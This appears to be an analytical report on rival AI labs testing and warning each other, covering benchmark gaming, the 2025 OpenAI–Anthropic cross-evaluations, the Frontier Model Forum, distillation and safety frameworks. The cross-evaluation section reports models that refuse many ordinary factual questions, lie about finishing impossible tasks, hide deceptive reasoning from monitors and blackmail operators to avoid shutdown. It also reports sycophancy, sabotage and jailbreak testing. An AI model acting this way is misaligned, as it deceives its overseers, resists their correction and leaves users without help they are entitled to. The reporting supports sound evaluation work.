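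### Which rules fix which problems

Equal access would remove the advantage that Meta and Google had over labs that didn't know about private testing, but it would not make Arena's scores accurate. If every lab published the best of 27 versions, every score would be about two standard deviations too high. Organisers can correct this by publishing all the scores or by scoring the chosen version again on new votes. Netflix similarly showed contestants their scores on one set of ratings and awarded the prize based on another.

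Disclosing who pays for a test lets readers take the funding into account and lets contributors decide whether to take part, but it doesn't stop the sponsor from practising on the questions. To prevent that, an organiser has to keep the questions and solutions private and run the test itself. Epoch did this for *AI co-mathematician* in May 2026, entering the Tier 4 problems itself without letting the system's developers see the problems or the work on them.

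New questions make leaked answers useless and can keep a test difficult, but they don't stop labs from tuning models to a familiar style, as Arena found. New questions are also expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and Epoch had approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. AI companies have the money and a strong interest in good tests. Several of them could split the cost of one, provided none of them sees the questions.

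## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Access to FrontierMath gave OpenAI an advantage over its rivals. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more even arrangement, in which each lab ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August.

Researchers tested the models in June and early July, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. All of the models were already on sale.

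| Tester | Rival's models | Behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Conflicting instructions, forbidden requests, invented facts, deception |
| Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Flattery, help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The Claude models can do either. Each lab also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

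OpenAI (2025) accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Both labs relaxed some safeguards outside the model, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models with weaker safeguards than ordinary customers would have encountered.

### Conflicting instructions and forbidden requests

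A company that builds a chatbot on a model gives the model standing instructions, which should take priority over anything a user types. In one of OpenAI's tests, which required the model to keep a password secret, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100%. When users spent several messages trying to talk a model out of an instruction, the Claude models did best, with o3 slightly behind.

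In another test, the model had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answers. o3 and o4-mini did well, and Sonnet 4 with reasoning off easily beat Opus 4 with reasoning on. The scores depended partly on where OpenAI put the instructions. OpenAI's models have an extra layer for developer instructions, which Claude models lack. When OpenAI used that layer, o3 scored above 98% and GPT-4.1 above 75%, but OpenAI left the layer out of the main comparison to make it fairer.

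OpenAI also measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce content its rules forbid. It asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 versions each, or roughly 1,200 attempts per model. An automated grader rated how harmful each reply was, and the main score covered only the most harmful 10%. OpenAI's reasoning models did slightly better than the Claude models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse than both groups.

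OpenAI's researchers read the replies themselves and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. The grader passed blunt refusals but often failed replies that politely steered the user towards something harmless. These errors affected every model, but the Claude models most. Basing the score on the worst replies also magnifies the errors. Suppose a model answers all 1,200 attempts safely, but the grader wrongly marks 12 replies as completely harmful. The error rate is 1%, but all 12 fall among the worst 120 replies, which determine the score, so it drops by 10 percentage points.

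o4-mini looked worse in Anthropic's tests than in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which alone would have led a customer to think it was one of the safer choices. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, lists it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 among the models that cooperated with harmful requests more readily than comparable Claude models. The summary rates o3 as better behaved than Opus 4 on most measures.

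### Refusing to answer or guessing

OpenAI also asked the models factual questions without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also invented more facts.

Refusals varied by subject. Both Claude models declined about a third of history questions and far more questions about music. OpenAI's refusal and accuracy rates imply roughly these results for every 100 music questions:

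| Model | Refused | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 62 | 19 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 5 | 14 |

Across all subjects in that test, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They differed in how often they answered, and whether answering more often is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose two models are right half the time when they answer, but the first answers all 100 questions and the second only 38. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the first model scores 50 − 100 = −50 and the second 19 − 38 = −19. If a wrong answer does half as much harm as a right one does good, the first scores 25 and the second 9.5. OpenAI adds that models with web access do so well on these questions that the test becomes almost trivial, so the results are of little use for judging a chatbot that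 can look things up.

### Deception and flattery

OpenAI designed its deception tests with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive people. They built 13 simulated jobs in which a model could do better by breaking a rule or lying. One gave the model an impossible programming task, to see whether it would claim to have finished. OpenAI ran each job 100 times per model and averaged the rates of deceptive behaviour.

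Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest average rates, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse. OpenAI also counted the jobs in which each model never or rarely misbehaved, because models that behave very differently can have the same average. A model that always lies in two of the 13 jobs and never in the others averages about 15%, as does one that lies 15% of the time in every job.

When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so plainly in its written reasoning. When Opus 4 did the same, it often avoided words related to deception, which would make the lie harder for a person or program monitoring its reasoning to catch. Some models also wrote that the situation looked like a test. They may have behaved differently as a result, but OpenAI could not tell by how much.

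Anthropic found that every model from both labs at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid being shut down. It also found that all of them except o3 were prone to sycophancy, which Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) defines as agreeing too much with users, even when their ideas are wrong or dangerous. Anthropic nevertheless judged that none of the models was "egregiously misaligned", meaning badly out of line with its developer's intentions.

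### What the labs learned and what they risked

OpenAI learned little new about its models' main faults. It wrote that Anthropic's criticisms, including those about misuse and flattery, broadly matched problems it was already working on. But the tests also covered some subjects outside OpenAI's usual range, such as whistleblowing, spiritual conversations and bizarre behaviour. The most useful discovery may have been the fault in OpenAI's own grader, which became clear when the grader had to mark a rival's style of refusal.

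Anthropic received an outside measurement of how often its models refused factual questions, and evidence that reasoning sometimes made Opus 4 behave worse. It may already have known about both. OpenAI recommended that Anthropic work on the refusals.

In return, each lab let a competitor publish a list of its product's faults. The timing was poor for OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a digest of Techzine's article, recounts that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, had just sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT running on GPT-4o had confirmed his suicidal thoughts. Anthropic's finding that the same model flattered users could support such a lawsuit.

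Publishing together gave both labs some protection, because a lab that published an unfair report could expect one in return. Both labs had also released newer models by the time the reports came out, and OpenAI answered several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested in the exercise.

### Why the results make a poor ranking

OpenAI warned readers that it was "not appropriate to draw sweeping claims from these results". Each lab knew its own models better than its rival's. The tests also put models in unusually difficult situations, so the rates do not measure how often the models misbehave in normal use.

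The way OpenAI built its tests is another problem. People wrote the conversations in its instruction test while looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI developed most of its deception scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. This should make OpenAI's models look worse than they are. But OpenAI publishes its scores on some of these tests whenever it releases a model, so it has had the opportunity and a reason to improve those scores.

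These two effects can be large. Suppose two models each fail 100 of 1,000 possible trick questions, and their weaknesses are unrelated. A tester collects 50 questions that model A fails. Model B fails only about 5 of them, although the models are equally good overall. A's developer then trains it to handle those 50 questions. A now scores 100% on them and B about 90%, a gap of 10 points, but A's advantage over all 1,000 questions is 5 points.

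DARPA avoided much of this in the 1980s by giving its speech teams the same new recordings, prepared by a government institute. In the 2025 exercise, each lab wrote, ran and marked its own tests. OpenAI suggested that standard testing tools would make later rounds easier and that independent evaluators, such as the government AI institutes in the United States and Britain, could help.

The results also soon became outdated. SQ Magazine pointed out that the labs finished testing before OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. A customer choosing a model on 27 August could therefore learn more about each lab's habits than about its latest product.

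### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

Earlier in August, after the testing ended, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from using its tools. Anthropic said OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI told Wired that testing rivals' systems was standard in the industry, and that it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic told Wired that it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

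Both labs therefore accepted that rivals should be able to test each other's models, but they disagreed about what else OpenAI had been doing with its access. Limits on use are hard to enforce because a lab can use the same connection to look for dangerous behaviour, see how far ahead a rival is, write software or collect answers for distillation. Competitors have continued to use access against each other. In August 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI would cut off access to its models for Cursor, a coding company owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor*, 2026).

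### A second agreement that fell through

By early December 2026 the two labs had published no second exercise, and no other lab had joined them. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September that the two had come close to repeating the exercise. According to a summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in 2026 to look for weaknesses and dangers in each other's models. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

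The labs then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted by Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan, a financial writer, suggests three obstacles:

- A tester learns where a rival's model breaks, which costs the rival immediately, while the safety benefit is spread across everyone.
- A tester could use the model's answers for distillation.
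- A written warning from a rival creates evidence that a lab knew of a danger before it released or kept selling a model.

These are guesses, and the first two fit the draft terms poorly. Anyone can already buy access to a commercial model, and a ban on keeping data would have made distillation a breach of contract. The legal danger is a more plausible explanation because nothing in the reported terms would have removed it. But the labs went ahead in 2025 despite a similar danger, so it cannot be the whole explanation unless their lawyers had become more worried about it.

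Musk regards that danger as a reason to do the tests. In July 2026 he proposed that leading labs review each other's models before release and hold a call every few weeks about safety, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September he argued that a lab that ignored a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability. That would give the lab a strong incentive to fix the fault, but also a reason not to invite the warning. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing probably cannot stay voluntary, because a lab that stays out avoids the paper trail. He also warns that if it were compulsory, two dominant labs could end up certifying each other and raising costs for smaller competitors without improving safety much.

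Reviewing models before release, as Musk proposes, would also go well beyond the 2025 exercise. A warning would be more useful then, because the lab could still delay or change the model. But the reviewer would see what its competitor was about to launch.

### Testing rivals without an agreement

A lab can test a rival's commercially available model without the rival's permission. Two months before the joint reports, Anthropic published a study of how its own and other companies' models behaved in fictional situations that left them few options. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that some of the models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

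Anthropic has continued to test other developers' models. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists an October 2025 study that put more than 300,000 questions to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI to see how each weighed competing values. The same month, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models, and it added 70 scenarios in January 2026. In July, Anthropic (2026) described simulations in which some models sabotaged code or helped with fraud. The models tested came from six developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

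These studies cover more companies than the joint exercise did, and other researchers can use Petri to check some of the results. But Anthropic alone chooses the tests and publishes the findings, so a rival has less reason to trust them. Anthropic is also limited to the access that the rival sells, whereas both labs relaxed safeguards for the 2025 tests.

Outside evaluators could avoid the conflict of interest, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with them. However, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about how independent the evaluators are and how well developed their methods are. An evaluator that depends on a lab for access or income has reason to avoid offending it, while a competitor has a strong incentive to look for faults.

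## The Frontier Model Forum: confidential sharing among rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic published the faults they found in each other's models. But a lab that discovers a way around a rival's safeguards may do better to report it privately, because people who want to misuse the model could learn the method from a public report. In March 2025, six American companies agreed to share such warnings confidentially through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

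### Members and absentees

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino 2023) described it as possibly the first true AI lobby. The Forum has the tax status of a trade association, but its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that it has a policy against lobbying (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

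Amazon and Meta have since joined the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum aims to identify good safety practices, advance research, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. By June 2026 it had allocated more than $10 million to security research and testing.

SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member of the Forum, and neither are any startups or smaller companies, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. No Chinese developer is a member either. These gaps limit how much a warning can achieve, because even if all six members block a trick for getting a model to help with a cyberattack, an attacker can still try it on another company's model. In February 2026 the Forum said it planned to try sharing with frontier labs outside its membership.

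### What the 2025 agreement covers

The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what the companies could safely tell each other. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes some trials that the group ran during that time. For example, the Forum briefed researchers at other members on jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and on OpenAI's reports about people misusing its models. These trials risked little because the companies were making the main findings public anyway.

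The final agreement covers three kinds of information. The examples in the table are general because the Forum does not publish the warnings.

| Category | Meaning | Example of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | A way of phrasing requests that makes several companies' models ignore their rules |
| Threats | Attempts to break into a model or manipulate it | The internet addresses that a group of hackers is using |
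| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Test results suggesting that a new model can help with a difficult step in making a biological weapon |

The agreement also limits what a company may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A lab that receives a collection of jailbreaks may use it to write artificial training examples that teach its own model to refuse similar requests, but not to make the model better at ordinary tasks.

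Sharing is voluntary, and nothing the Forum has published obliges a member to report what it finds. The Forum wants to keep this sharing separate from the incident reports that the law can require companies to send to the government. It argues that labs will hold back early warnings if each one might trigger a legal duty to report. That argument is plausible, but the separation also suits the members, who would rather discuss a near miss with each other than with a regulator.

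### The first year's results

The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity. A question about how a virus infects cells is dual-use because a medical student and a terrorist might both ask it.

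In May the Forum added that the warnings had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it did not describe any. It has not published how many warnings members exchanged, who sent them, or how quickly recipients fixed the problems. The full agreement is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it, as a commenter noted in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

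Secrecy about the warnings makes sense, since a published jailbreak is useful to attackers until every company has fixed it. But the Forum could publish totals. If it reported that members had exchanged 40 warnings and fixed 35 of the flaws within a month, attackers would learn almost nothing, while outsiders could see whether the system was working. Totals for each company would also show whether some members receive warnings without sharing any. Without such figures, the main evidence that the agreement works is the satisfaction of the companies that run it.

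### Why a warning costs less than a method

A lab can benefit from warning a rival even if it cares only about its own profits. Suppose lab A finds a flaw that also affects lab B's model. If somebody exploits the flaw in B's model to attack a hospital, A will gain $20 million from customers who leave B. But A will lose $50 million because the scandal will make customers and governments more suspicious of all AI, for a net loss of $30 million. A warning that makes the attack 10 percentage points less likely is therefore worth $3 million to A on average.

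Now suppose A has found a training method that improves its model and wins the same $20 million worth of customers from B. If A shares the method, it loses that business and gets nothing in return. A therefore has good reason to share the flaw but keep the method secret.

This depends on how much of the damage spreads to A. If the scandal would cost A only $10 million, A would profit from the attack and have a selfish reason to stay silent.

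The difference between a warning and a method is also less clear in practice. A warning about a dangerous capability can reveal how advanced an unreleased model is, as Ding's model of such warnings assumes. Safety methods can also improve a product. If a lab finds a better way to tell medical students from terrorists, its model will refuse fewer harmless questions, and biologists will be more willing to pay for it. A rival may use this method under the Forum's rules to improve its safeguards, but the rival will probably gain some customers too.

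The Forum acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value when companies fear that it will put them at a competitive disadvantage or expose them to penalties or lawsuits. A private channel may still make labs more willing to share. The commenter who pointed out that the agreement was secret suggested that a lab's lawyers and press officers might let its researchers send other labs sensitive safety work that they would not be allowed to publish.

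### Distillation in 2026

Commercial interests and safety are especially hard to separate in distillation, where a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that they had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, and said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

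Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly bought access from resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy customer could easily reach. Anthropic says it detected the activity because hundreds of accounts that appeared to be working together sent tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

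A reseller can hide this pattern by spreading its requests across several AI companies. Suppose each company investigates any reseller that sends it 10,000 similar requests in a week. A reseller that sends 6,000 to each of three companies will avoid investigation, but the companies would catch it if they shared their counts, which total 18,000. Anthropic reported that other companies had seen some of the same culprits on their own systems, which helped Anthropic identify them.

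Anthropic presents distillation mainly as a threat to national security. A copied model may acquire the original's ability to find software vulnerabilities without its safeguards, and if its developer lets anyone download it, nobody can take it back. But US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation also costs American labs billions of dollars in profit a year, as Bloomberg reported in *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). OpenAI complained to Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work.

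In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

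### Were the labs working together or not?

Reports of the American labs' response seem to contradict each other. In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical signs of distillation with other labs. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed this, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

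On 4 June, however, Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that antitrust law had made the Forum cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. "We have not had a conversation about how to counter ...", he added (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). In August, contributors to Just Security went further, writing that American companies were not collaborating to stop distillation.

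Most of the contradiction disappears if rival labs help each other detect distillation but choose their countermeasures independently. A lab can describe the accounts and patterns it has seen. It might also share hashed prompts, which are short codes calculated from the text of requests. Two labs can compare codes to check whether they received the same request without showing each other the text, although with an ordinary hash even a small change in wording produces a different code.

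Countermeasures could require the labs to act together, for example by all refusing to serve the same reseller or all delaying the release of a new model. Competitors who make such agreements risk breaking antitrust law, so it makes sense that the Forum's lawyers would allow some discussion of detection but none of joint defences.

The April report and Meserole's testimony can therefore both be accurate, but together they suggest that the labs were sharing less than the headlines implied. Meserole was speaking only for the Forum, though, and labs may have exchanged more in direct contact with each other. Anthropic's February statement does not mention the Forum. Just Security's article acknowledges that the Forum's members share some information, so its broader claim makes sense only as a description of joint countermeasures. Its writers had helped develop a bill to protect such cooperation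 from antitrust claims, which gave them a reason to stress how little of it there was.

### Has the sharing helped?

Nobody has published evidence that sharing reduced distillation. In its February report, Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. In its September report, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July and more than 151 million to Alibaba between May and July. These figures show that distillation was still common months after the labs had begun sharing. They don't prove that it grew, because the reports cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at spotting it.

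In October Anthropic reported early results suggesting that new safeguards on its own service left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect. A lab can evidently do a lot alone, but if only one lab protects itself well, distillers can switch to its rivals. In September the security agencies still thought that companies needed to set up more sharing with each other. They listed Grok, whose maker is outside the Forum, among the models that Chinese companies had copied.

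Meserole also told Congress that foreign models used to match American ones after 12 to 18 months but now do so after four to six. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) quotes him as saying that this was probably related to the growth of distillation. Distillation may well have contributed, but the timing alone is weak evidence because foreign labs were also improving their own methods. Just Security cites a smaller change measured by the UK's AI Security Institute. On cybersecurity tasks, models that anyone can download were six to ten months behind closed models in 2025 and four to seven months behind in mid-2026.

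### How nuclear operators inspect each other

American nuclear power companies have a much stronger arrangement, which they created after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they found the fault in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators of Three Mile Island, which had a similar reactor. On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

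The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. INPO circulates reports of equipment failures and mistakes, much as the Forum circulates warnings about AI. But it also inspects every plant, using teams that include experienced staff on loan from other power companies. The inspectors watch people work for around two weeks, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

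INPO shares the grades with the industry's leaders but not with the public. Joseph Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of the institute's early years, describes how INPO's president showed the grades to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting. Executives with poor grades had to face colleagues who knew that an accident at a badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. The companies' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also required its customers to belong to INPO and took the grades into account when it set premiums.

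Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to make the necessary changes. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the chief executive soon retired. Rees concludes that INPO's private pressure relied on the regulator's power in the background, and Askell and colleagues explain INPO's success the same way.

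Inspections can miss serious problems too. INPO had been inspecting the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for two decades when, in 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

### What the AI labs lack

INPO had an easier task than the Forum because its members rarely competed. In the 1980s most American power companies were local monopolies that charged prices set by state regulators. In the earlier example, lab A stood to win customers worth $20 million if B had a scandal. A power company in Ohio would have gained no customers from a scandal in Pennsylvania, but it would still have suffered from the public's reaction. Federal law also required every reactor owner to help pay for damage from another owner's accident once that owner's insurance ran out. The companies could share methods freely, since a better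 maintenance routine at one company took no business from a company in another state.

INPO survived after many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, so competition doesn't have to destroy an arrangement like this once it is established. But power companies sell an identical product, so they had less to fear than AI labs do from showing each other how they worked. An inspector from a rival lab might see an unreleased model or the method behind it.

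AI labs depend on each other's safety to some extent, because a disaster caused by one lab's model could bring strict rules for all of them. However, the Forum's three tasks do not include inspecting or grading its members, and it has no insurer that charges careless members more. It also cannot count on a regulator like the one that shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Every company that runs a commercial American reactor belongs to INPO, whereas SpaceXAI can compete with the Forum's members without joining.

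Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a separate organisation that might fill some of these gaps. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Most brokers must join that authority, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies plan to start theirs without government oversight, so they would need some other way to stop a lab from leaving when it dislikes a decision.

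## Safety frameworks: copied between labs, then loosened

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't inspect its members, so each lab decides for itself when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Most leading labs have published a safety framework that sets out how they will decide. Anthropic published its own in September 2023, hoping that competition would push rivals to match it, and several did. But Anthropic and OpenAI later allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a rival went ahead without similar ones, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't.

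### One threshold, its test and its safeguards

A framework links a dangerous ability to the protections a lab must have in place before it goes further. The level of ability that triggers those protections is a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had one for weapons:

- Threshold: the model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
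- Test: Anthropic compares what such people could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year.
- Safeguards: the model must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and Anthropic must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from most thieves, including criminal and terrorist groups.

Anthropic ran these tests on versions of the model without safety training, since that training can hide a model's capabilities. It also required itself to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it.

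In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, so it turned on the stricter safeguards. These include classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current policy, writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that more than nine months of further work, including a well-funded randomised trial, had still not produced compelling evidence that the risk was high.

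### From Anthropic to the Seoul commitments

The idea came from outside the labs. Karnofsky worked on it in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. Anthropic (2023) thanked the group for its help with the first policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" these rules and would like every frontier developer to have some. It called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the rules.

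Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the voluntary commitments recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that sixteen companies signed, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Others joined later.

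Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to define which risks the company considered "intolerable", and the company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Each company therefore chose the level at which it would have to stop.

Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok, have since published frameworks too. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, cited in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act build on the idea by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they leave most of the contents to the companies.

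### A race to the top

When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it hoped other labs would adopt the same standard and create a "race to the top". A lab that can't release its next model without safeguards has a commercial reason to develop them quickly. If the model would earn $100 million a month, finishing the safeguards two months sooner is worth $200 million.

The promise to wait puts a lab at a disadvantage if its rivals have not made it, so the argument depends on other labs copying that promise as well as the tests and paperwork.

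Labs have copied parts of each other's safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Another footnote credits Meta's framework with helping to shape the criteria OpenAI uses to choose which dangers to track. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons also closely resembles Anthropic's. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021.

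The footnotes are better evidence of copying than the similar thresholds, which could also have come from METR promoting the same approach to several labs and governments asking for it. Nobody can say how many labs would have written a framework if Anthropic had not.

The policy also changed how Anthropic itself worked. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on weapons topics without something like it. Running the classifiers required help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made that help easier to get. He is less sure that the results justified the effort. Security work focused on a few prominent measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, and he worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it more broadly.

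### How the terms changed

To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic stated in a footnote to its first policy that the danger from other companies' models did not make the same danger acceptable in its own. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency in which a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe.

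Thirteen months later, Anthropic reversed that position in another footnote. It said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It reasoned that in that case its own models would add little to the total risk.

This reasoning can be correct for one lab and still be dangerous if every lab uses it. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a terrorist attack, and a second unprotected model would raise that to only 11%, because most attackers could already use the first. The second lab's safeguards would then prevent one percentage point of risk instead of ten. If the second lab dropped them, a third lab's safeguards would seem to matter even less.

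OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, six months after Anthropic's footnote. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, although it was in some ways stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. METR had suggested exceptions of this kind in 2023, so OpenAI may not have taken the idea from Anthropic.

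Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further. It separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

| Policy | If the lab can't meet its safeguards | If a rival is less careful |
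|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Use equally strong temporary measures, or restrict training and release | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Don't release; for the most dangerous capabilities, stop development | May lower its safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival |
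| Anthropic, February 2026 | Report the gap publicly; delay only in certain competitive situations | No promise to delay unless Anthropic has a significant lead |

The new policy also added obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it will grade itself against. An outside reviewer must examine the risk report if it covers especially capable models and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by citing the risks its rivals create, it must explain the comparison, and its board and an outside trust that oversees the company must approve.

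### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that a careful lab that stopped alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful lab would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

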